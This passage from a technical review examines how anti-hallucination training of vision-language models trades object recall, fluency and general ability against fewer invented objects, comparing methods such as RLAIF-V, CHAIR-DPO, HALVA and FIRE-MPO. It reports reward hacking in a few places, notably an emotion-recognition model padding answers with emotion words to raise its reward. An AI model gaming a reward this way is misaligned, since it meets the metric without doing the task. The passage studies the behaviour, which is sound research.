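This table omits HA-DPO because its gain was too small to give a stable ratio. Lee got better results than HA-DPO on both measures by asking the untrained model to describe the image "briefly", which gave a CHAIRi of 11.5% and a recall of 79.0%.

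Ending a caption early reduces hallucination because hallucinated objects tend to come late. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) had already shown that training data can affect hallucination by changing when a model stops writing. Removing the 20% of instruction-tuning examples that most harmed the model's ability to end its answers reduced hallucination by about 23%. Removing the least harmful examples instead nearly doubled the length of the model's answers, although the average length of the training texts barely changed.

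The trained versions of LLaVA also leave out objects that the untrained model mentions late in its captions, though they don't end their own captions early. Lee sorted the objects in each untrained caption by where they first appeared. The RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR versions dropped 3 to 7% of the real objects in the first third and 36 to 51% of those in the last third.

Lee measured the overall balance between accuracy and recall with an F1 score, which weights the two equally and counts each kind of object once per caption. The score was 76.9 before training and between 75.7 and 78.7 for the four trained versions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For someone who minds an invented object much more than a missing one, though, all four trained versions are better than the original.

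### Why longer captions don't bring the objects back

If the trained models were missing objects only because they stopped too soon, making them write more should restore those objects. Lee tested this by lowering the end marker's score by up to 10. As long as fewer than 5% of captions hit the length limit, this recovered at most 2% of the lost recall for RLAIF-V, 9% for CHAIR-DPO and 4% for CSR.

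The captions did get longer. CHAIR-DPO's grew from 78 to 117 words on average. But of the 989 object mentions added across the 500 images, only 38 named a kind of object that the caption had not already named. RLAIF-V also repeated objects. For example, it added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

Training changed which objects the models name, and stopping later doesn't undo that. Well before the captions end, between tokens 20 and 100, CHAIR-DPO and CSR make 85 to 99% as many object mentions as the untrained model but introduce only 39 to 68% as many new kinds of object. Choosing the most probable token at every step probably makes this worse. If training makes "knife" slightly less probable than "the meal" at one position, the knife never appears there, even if its probability is still substantial.

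HA-DPO, by contrast, had lost only 4.5 points of recall and recovered 58% of them. To match the untrained model's recall fully, though, it had to write so much that 61% of its captions hit the length limit and 83% of its object mentions were repeats. Its CHAIRi was then 1.7 points below the untrained model's because repeated mentions of correct objects diluted the errors. When Lee counted each kind of object once, HA-DPO's hallucination rate was no better than the untrained model's and possibly slightly worse.

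### Restoring objects from the original caption

The untrained model's caption of the same image mentions about half of the real objects that the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR models leave out. Lee used this to repair the trained models' captions without further training. For each kind of object that only the untrained model mentioned, the method looks up the probability the untrained model gave that word and, if it is high enough, adds a sentence such as "There is also a truck in the image."

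Lee chose the thresholds on one set of images and tested them on another. On the test images, the untrained model had a recall of 80.1% and a hallucination rate of 26.9%. The rates below count each kind of object once per caption, so they are higher than CHAIRi.

| Model | Hallucination rate before restoring (%) | Hallucination rate after restoring (%) | Recall after restoring (%) | Added objects that are real (%) |
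|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 8.4 | 21.6 | 79.2 | 45 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.6 | 25.0 | 79.5 | 41 |
| CSR | 12.2 | 25.8 | 79.7 | 45 |

Restoring objects recovered almost all of the lost recall but undid 72% of RLAIF-V's reduction in hallucination, 90% of CHAIR-DPO's and 93% of CSR's. More than half of the added objects were not in the image. In one failure, the method correctly restored a truck but also added a car and a fire hydrant from a parking-lot scene that the untrained model had hallucinated.

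At this level of recall, the restored CHAIR-DPO and CSR captions were no better than those of the untrained model stopped very slightly early. RLAIF-V's captions were still about 3 points better. Restoring only the most probable objects worked better. This recovered about half of the lost recall and beat early stopping by 5.4 points for RLAIF-V and 4.4 for CHAIR-DPO.

Training mostly removed doubtful objects, like the fork and the cup in the example, but many of these were real. About 73% of the kinds of object mentioned in the untrained models' captions were in the images, compared with only about 40% of those the trained models left out.

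### What improvement remains?

At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi was still 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the early-stopped model's on the two sets of MSCOCO images. The difference was 2.4 to 4.6 points for CHAIR-DPO and 1.3 to 2.5 for CSR. Dilution could again explain some of this, because the trained captions repeat objects more than the shortened ones do. Repeats don't affect CHAIRs, which on the first set was 14.8% for RLAIF-V against 22.4% for the model stopped at the same recall, and 14.0% against 18.6% for CHAIR-DPO. CSR's gain disappears on this measure, at 21.0% against 20.0%.

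A lower error rate at equal recall still doesn't prove better use of the image. A model could learn which objects are usually hallucinated in captions and avoid those words whatever the image shows. To check, Lee took the untrained model's captions and measured how training had changed the log-probability of each object word, first with the right image and then with a different one.

| Model | Change for real objects | Change for hallucinated objects | Difference with the right image | Difference with a wrong image |
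|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

RLAIF-V made hallucinated objects about 67 times less likely relative to real ones, and most of that effect disappeared when the model was given the wrong image. This is good evidence that it learned to use the image to tell real objects from hallucinated ones. RLAIF-V also made real objects less likely, which fits its loss of recall. CHAIR-DPO's preference was just as strong with the wrong image, so it seems to have learned mainly from the text.

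RLAIF-V also does well on AMBER, where its CHAIR score fell from 7.5% to 3.0% while coverage fell by only 1.8 points. Early stopping reproduced only 20% of that improvement, but it reproduced all of CSR's improvement on the same images. Whether trained models see better or mention less therefore depends on both the training method and the benchmark.

The POPE results suggest the opposite. RLAIF-V's accuracy on the random questions fell from 88.4% before training to 82.8% after it, because the model answered "yes" less often. When Lee shifted the untrained model's answers towards "no" until it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V did, the two accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points. On these questions, training had made RLAIF-V more cautious but no better at recognising objects.

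Lee, Bu and Gao (2026) reached a compatible result in *What Does Anti-Hallucination Training Buy?* They shortened the untrained model's captions to the same recall as the trained model's, then measured how many of the remaining removals of hallucinated objects a small probe on the frozen model could reproduce. On MSCOCO images, the probe reproduced the smallest share for RLAIF-V.

These results come from one model released in 2023, with one prompt and one decoding method, and they cover only objects. The four versions are also not a random sample of methods, since Lee left out OPA-DPO for technical reasons and POVID because it had not lowered recall. POVID had also barely lowered CHAIRi, and it raised the CHAIR score on AMBER from 7.5% to 9.8%.

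### Do newer models also say less?

The same trade-off appears in methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on three models. On LLaVA-NeXT, methods with less hallucination tended to have lower recall, with a correlation of 0.73 on MSCOCO and 0.70 between the corresponding measures on AMBER. Each correlation apparently rests on only seven points, so the pattern is only suggestive. Two methods lowered hallucination on MSCOCO while preserving recall.

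*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests preference training on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It compares several ways of training the model and scores captions with the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are real, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. The last column uses labels for 160 kinds of object, twice as many as MSCOCO has.

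| Training | AMBER | MSCOCO labels | Expanded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Plain DPO improved the balance on all three, which the trained versions of LLaVA did not, so preference training does not have to make captions poorer. But the same DPO model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%, so its recognition did not improve in general. OPA-DPO, which also reduced coverage on LLaVA, did worse than no training.

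GRPO also did worse than no training on all three. When Long and colleagues rewarded whole captions for a low hallucination rate, the rate fell to 4%, but coverage also fell sharply. Rewarding the balanced score instead increased coverage but raised the hallucination rate to 17%. The F1 reward did succeed on InstructBLIP, perhaps because InstructBLIP began with far more errors to remove.

They attribute the problem partly to giving one reward to a whole caption, so that a single invented fork also counts against the correct bowl and table. Their method, SCAPO, divides the caption into short segments and scores each separately:

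- A segment with any hallucinated object gets −1.
- A segment that correctly names a new object gets +1.
- A segment that only repeats correct objects gets 0.
- A segment with no recognised objects gets −0.1.

Only the tokens in a segment receive its reward. The next table shows how much the labels used for training matter.

| Training labels for SCAPO | Coverage, MSCOCO labels (%) | Coverage, expanded labels (%) | Coverage, AMBER (%) | Hallucination, AMBER (%) |
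|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 4.9 |
| MSCOCO | 78.8 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 4.6 |
| Expanded | 73.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 4.8 |

With MSCOCO labels, the model learned to name the 80 kinds of object it was rewarded for and little else. A model can therefore learn to satisfy recall narrowly, just as it can CHAIR. The expanded labels improved results more broadly, including on AMBER, where coverage rose by 9 points with almost no change in the hallucination rate.

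Qwen says more after training rather than less, but this raises a similar question. It may have learned to recognise more objects, or it may have become more willing to mention objects it could already recognise. Telling these apart would require comparing it with an untrained Qwen that keeps listing objects until it reaches the same coverage.

### Does CHAIR count the right things?

A description can mention an absent object without claiming that it is in the picture, as "a bench for people to sit on" does when no people are shown. Every comparison so far counts such mentions as errors. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* calls them non-assertive and divides them into four types: statements of purpose, like the bench example, descriptions of a representation ("a painting of a ship"), denials ("no cars are visible") and hedges ("possibly a remote control").

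The researchers had GPT-4o classify object mentions in captions written by five models, and human annotators agreed with about 91% of the labels in a sample. The CHAIR metric counted about half of the non-assertive mentions, which don't assert that the object is present, as hallucinations.

| Model | Mentions that are non-assertive (%) | Asserted objects that are absent (%) | Non-assertive mentions CHAIR counts as errors (%) | Real hallucinations CHAIR catches (%) |
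|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3 | 28.2 | 46 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0 | 6.6 | 49 | 68 |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.2 | 7.0 | 54 | 69 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 4.4 | 5.7 | 46 | 64 |

Counting non-assertive mentions of objects as hallucinations hardly affects CHAIR's results for LLaVA-1.5. In 1,000 object mentions, CHAIR would wrongly count about 6 non-assertive ones and correctly count about 256 hallucinations. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the numbers would be about 25 and 43, so over a third of the mentions counted as hallucinations would be counted wrongly. These are rough estimates because they apply rates from the benchmark's selected examples to ordinary captions.

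The last column may make CHAIR look worse than it is. CHAIR counts an object as present if a human-written caption mentions it, whereas the benchmark relies only on MSCOCO's object labels. Some of the hallucinations that CHAIR seems to miss may be real objects that nobody labelled.

THRONE, a measure that uses a language model to interpret captions, rarely counted denials as hallucinations, but it still counted more than half of the hedged mentions.

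These mistakes matter more when CHAIR supplies the training signal. If an answer correctly says that an empty street has no cars, CHAIR-DPO can count "cars" as a hallucination and reject the answer. The model would then learn to avoid saying that objects are absent and, for the same reason, to avoid admitting doubt.

Non-assertive mentions are too rare in LLaVA's captions to explain RLAIF-V's drop from 14.4% to 3.4%. For newer models, a difference of one or two points in CHAIR could come entirely from how often they write "possibly" or "no people are visible".

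## What do fewer errors cost in fluency and general ability?

How reducing errors affects fluency and general ability depends heavily on how developers train the model. Some models lose general ability or start writing unnatural text as their errors fall, while others keep or improve their scores on general tests. There is little evidence on fluency because papers on hallucination rarely measure it.

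### How researchers measure fluency

A text is fluent if it is grammatical, coherent and free of repetition, whether or not it is accurate. For example, "There is a fork on the table" is fluent even if the picture shows no fork.

The most common automatic measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

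The probabilities $p$ usually come from a separate scoring model, since training has changed the probabilities of the model under test. Repetition lowers perplexity, even though lower values are supposed to mean more natural text. For example, if each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is 10. If the model under test then repeats the sentence word for word, and the scoring model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text drops to 3.3.

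Perplexity can also favour hallucinations in image descriptions. A text-only scorer assigns a high probability to a fork beside a plate of broccoli, so it may rate a caption that invents the fork as more natural than an accurate one that mentions something unusual.

A simpler check for repetition is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. If no word recurs within the ten-token sentence, repeating the sentence lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5. Longer texts tend to reuse more words even without repeated sentences, so the ratios can be compared fairly only between texts of similar length.

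People or language models can also rate fluency directly. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter model rate the output of text models they had steered towards or away from a topic. Its fluency scores, from 0 to 2, exactly matched a human's on 1,004 of 1,188 texts. The type-token ratio tracked these ratings more closely than perplexity did.

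Raters need clear instructions to score fluency separately from accuracy. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instructs GPT-5.1 to ignore factual errors and not to penalise text cut off by a length limit.

Hallucination papers seldom measure fluency. *First Logit Boosting* (2026), for example, reports CHAIR, Cover, Hal and Cog, none of which measures it. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) is an exception. It reports a perplexity of 10.23 on MMHalBench for a method that suppresses hallucinated words during generation, compared with 11.75 for ordinary sampling and 10.50 for beam search. The paper calls this tentative evidence and says that stronger claims would need human evaluation.

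### How a penalty on a few words reaches the rest

Token-weighted losses concentrate training on the words where the error occurs, but the same parameters produce every other word. If a medical model wrote "right" when it should have written "left", training might correct this by raising the score of "left" in many contexts at once. If "left" had a probability of 1% at some unrelated position, adding 5 to its score would raise that to 60%, and the model would start writing "left" where it makes no sense.

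A change of 5 is not extreme. If the loss counts only one word in each answer, the whole margin has to come from those two words. In the earlier dog example, that meant a difference of 40 in their log ratios. The loss does not change if the surrounding words become less natural. A strange word also becomes part of the context for everything the model writes after it.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues therefore treat the KL regulariser in FIRE-MPO as essential.

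### What KL divergence penalises in each direction

KL divergence is not symmetrical, so developers have to choose a direction. For the next token $v$, the two versions are

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

Take the sentence "A dog lies on the ..." and three possible next words.

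| Model | carpet | rug | piano | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Stops using "rug" | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Starts using "piano" | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Forward KL penalises the loss of "rug" over twelve times as heavily as the new use of "piano". It averages over the words the reference model would generate, so it preserves that model's variety. Reverse KL averages over the words the trained model generates, so it mainly suppresses words that are unlikely under the reference model. Its penalty for losing "rug" is small, and a model trained with this penalty alone can end up repeating a few safe phrases.

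The objective behind DPO uses reverse KL. Sarkar and colleagues chose forward KL for HALVA because they train on fixed answers instead of sampling new ones from the model. Forward KL sums over the whole vocabulary, but their penalty, as they write it, covers only the words that occur in a correct answer. The penalty's gradient can only make those words more likely, so the penalty works partly like training the model to imitate good answers.

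Experiments on text models don't settle which direction of KL divergence is better. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while forward KL kept several and protected against forgetting. But reverse KL worked better for mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), probably because forward KL kept the output more varied than was useful.

### What happened when FIRE-MPO lost its regulariser?

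FIRE-MPO gives the two directions equal weight. The table shows how HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored when the team removed one or both. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are the question sets described earlier, and the last column is the GREEN score for chest X-ray reports.

| Regulariser | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | Report score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.40 | 60.75 | 58.42 |
| Reverse KL only | 66.35 | 59.65 | 80.98 |
| Forward KL only | 65.97 | 59.65 | 78.84 |
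| Both | 68.14 | 60.31 | 80.70 |

Removing the regulariser entirely lowered the model's GREEN score on reports by 22.28 points, leaving it 13 points below its score before preference training. Answers to questions changed much less, perhaps because errors have more room to build up in a report. But GREEN measures clinical content more than fluency, so the drop doesn't show that the reports became repetitive or ungrammatical.

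Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues credit forward KL with most of the benefit and say that removing it lowers the report score from 80.70 to 58.42. Their table contradicts this, since reverse KL alone scored 80.98, the highest of the four settings. Either direction prevented the collapse. Using both scored 1.8 points higher on SLAKE than reverse KL alone. When the team compared one attempt with four, using both also gave the most accurate first attempts while keeping some variety.

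It is also unclear which words the regulariser protects, because the paper's equation applies it at every token but the pseudocode applies it only to the edited phrases. The pseudocode version would stop those phrases from changing too much and protect the surrounding text only indirectly.

#### Mask-DPO on two models

Mask-DPO also restricts the reward to the parts that differ, but has no KL regulariser. The team's comparison with it suggests that the danger depends on the model. Precision here is how much of what a report states is right, and recall is how much of the correct report it covers.

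| Model and training | Report score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 71.55 | 76.44 | 58.47 |
| With Mask-DPO | 58.42 | 58.98 | 55.59 |
| With FIRE-MPO | 80.70 | 82.54 | 63.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.18 | 85.08 | 71.18 |
| With Mask-DPO | 75.11 | 79.83 | 76.27 |
| With FIRE-MPO | 76.22 | 89.53 | 73.89 |

Mask-DPO lowered the report score from 71.6 to 58.4 on the medical model but raised it from 72.2 to 75.1 on Qwen. On the medical model, precision fell far more than recall, which suggests that the reports gained false findings rather than losing true ones.

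Mask-DPO's 58.42 and its overall average both match the ablation without a regulariser, so the two rows appear to be one training run. Mask-DPO also lacks FIRE-MPO's damaged images, but their absence can't explain the gap, because FIRE-MPO without them scored 81.79 on reports. On Qwen, FIRE-MPO beat Mask-DPO by only 1.1 points. The 22-point loss is therefore a result for one model, and leaving out the regulariser does not always cause such a large loss.

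Some losses would not show up in a fluency measure. In one of the team's examples, the original medical model correctly answers that the costophrenic angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs, are preserved, and explains what this means. After DPO, the whole answer is "No", which is grammatical but wrong and much less useful. FIRE-MPO keeps both the correct answer and the explanation.

### HALVA's drift from the original model

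Sarkar and colleagues found that HA-DPO and the EOS method from *Less is More* moved LLaVA-1.5-7B much further from its starting point than HALVA did. The next table shows performance on tests of general ability. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in images, and MME covers a wide range of yes/no questions.

| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | MM-Vet | MME | LLaVA-Bench |
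|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5 | 58.3 | 31.1 | 1510.7 | 65.4 |
| HA-DPO | 77.6 | 56.7 | 30.7 | 1502.6 | 66.2 |
| EOS | 77.6 | 55.2 | 31.4 | 1424.4 | 65.8 |
| HALVA | 78.5 | 58.2 | 32.1 | 1527.0 | 67.2 |

HALVA matched or beat the original model on every test except TextVQA, where it lost 0.1 points. The researchers report statistically significant losses for both other methods. On two 13-billion-parameter models, HALVA's largest loss was 0.2 points, also on TextVQA. The 7B model named more of the objects in AMBER's images, with coverage rising from 51.0% to 53.0% as hallucination fell.

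These results fit the idea that drift damages general ability, but they don't prove it. The three methods used different data as well as different losses, and HALVA's loss penalises drift directly. When the team lowered the weight of that penalty from 0.4 to 0.01, the model drifted much further, but the plot of this experiment doesn't show results on general tests. HALVA also reduced hallucination in captions less than HA-DPO did, and a smaller change to the model may have fewer side effects.

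Sarkar and colleagues offer caption length as evidence that HALVA preserves the model's language ability. The larger models' results support this, since their captions barely changed in length. But the 7B model's captions shrank from 100.6 to 92.2 words, almost as much as with HA-DPO (91.0). Length is also a poor measure of fluency, because a model can fill the same space with repetition, as Lee found.

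### When more words earn more reward

Rewarding a model for matching words can make its answers harder to read. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward compares the model's emotion words with those chosen by human annotators and treats synonyms as the same emotion. Adding synonyms therefore doesn't lower the reward, and adding different emotions makes a match more likely. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words, which the researchers call reward hacking and describe as less readable.

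They tried multiplying the reward by a penalty for extra words. If the annotators chose $k$ words and the model gives a larger number $n$, the three versions are

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{n - k + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log k}{\log n}$$

The second column below shows how much of the reward is left when the annotators chose two words and the model gives eight.

| Penalty | Share of reward kept | Emotion recognition score | Overlong answers |
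|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.39 | Yes |
| $P_3$ | 33% | 68.05 | No |
| $P_2$ | 25% | 67.79 | No |
| $P_1$ | 14% | 67.44 | No |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the score by less than one point. The true loss may be smaller, because some of the score without a penalty could have come from extra words that raised it by chance. The strictest penalty, $P_1$, also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the team recommends the other two. With $P_3$, however, if the annotators chose a single word, any longer answer loses the entire reward because $\log k$ is zero.

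Lian and colleagues had removed GRPO's KL penalty because it limited performance, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would have prevented the long lists. They also checked length but didn't have anyone rate readability. The training reduced some general ability. Compared with an earlier version of the model, scores on four sentiment tests fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while recognition of specific emotions mostly improved.

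### Fluency after repeated rounds of DPO

The most direct measurements come from video captioning. In *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in rounds. In each round, the model wrote pairs of captions, a text model counted the missing and hallucinated events in each, and DPO favoured the caption with clearly fewer errors. The updated model became the reference model for the next round.

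Replacing the reference model weakens its protection. DPO penalises only the distance from the previous round, so a series of small permitted changes can take the model a long way from where it began. To counter this, the team added a loss that raises the probability of reference captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{gt}} \mid x)\big]$$

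Here $y_{\text{gt}}$ is the reference caption and $\lambda = 0.1$. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would make reference captions less likely.) The team then counted the captions that contained unintelligible or otherwise unnatural patterns.

| Rounds of DPO completed | Unnatural captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None, one or two | 0 |
| Three | 1.9 |
| Four | 0.9 |
| Five | 2.9 |
| Six | 2.1 |
| Seven | 12.0 |

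Two rounds of preference optimisation did no visible harm, but by the seventh about one caption in eight was unnatural. Without the added loss for imitating reference captions, the captions improved fastest but became unnatural soonest. Imitating the chosen captions instead did not help, perhaps because the model had written those itself. Tang and colleagues warn that benchmark scores sometimes stayed high after unnatural text had appeared, so a team that tracked only errors could miss the problem.

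To repair the damage, they captioned many videos with the round-six model, discarded the unnatural captions and trained a copy of the model from before DPO on the remaining 180,000. This returned the rate of unnatural captions to zero. After one more round of DPO, the final model's total error rate was 13.7%, down from 53.6% before any preference training, and its repetition rate was 1.4%, down from 36.0%. The team had also considered repetition when choosing preference pairs, so part of the training directly discouraged it.

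A later version of the model keeps the loss on reference captions. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *video-SALMONN 2* that it makes 28% fewer captioning errors and remains competitive with similar-sized models on question answering.

DPO can also reduce repetition that an earlier training stage caused. *D-ORCA* (2026) describes an audio-visual model with a repetition rate of 21.8% after supervised training. GRPO alone reduced this to 4.3%, and adding a round of DPO before GRPO reduced it to 0.7%. Other video captioning teams use length rewards. *AVoCaDO* (2025) gives the full reward below 2,048 tokens and reduces it to zero at 4,096, while *AVSCap* (2026) also sets a minimum of 200 tokens to discourage captions with too little detail. These rules are crude because a caption that repeats itself for 1,900 tokens still gets the full length reward.

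### Is the trade-off necessary?

Models can make fewer errors without losing much fluency or general ability. HALVA reduced hallucination with almost no loss on general tests, and the final video captioning model made fewer errors and repeated itself less. DA-DPO kept most of the visual reasoning accuracy that ordinary DPO lost with the same preference pairs.

Optimising a reward too hard can make a model's answers worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small text model with reinforcement learning. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward, but a judge preferred the model's answers more often. In another comparison, they replaced the raw reward $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reference answer. This caps the reward at 1, so extreme scores bring little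 benefit. After adjusting for length, the model's answers beat those from before reinforcement learning 70.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% when it was trained on the raw reward.

Accuracy, detail and general ability can improve together. VCap, the captioning method from Lu and colleagues, raised factuality and coverage. It also raised average accuracy on four sets of image questions from 64.7% to 66.6%, without training on questions. A version trained on video improved on three of four sets of video questions and lost 0.3 points on the fourth.

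Removing the small text-quality score from VCap's reward lowered the average on CapMAS only from 81.5 to 81.4, but CapMAS mainly measures content, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the writing. The human annotators checked the facts in VCap's very long captions but did not judge their readability.
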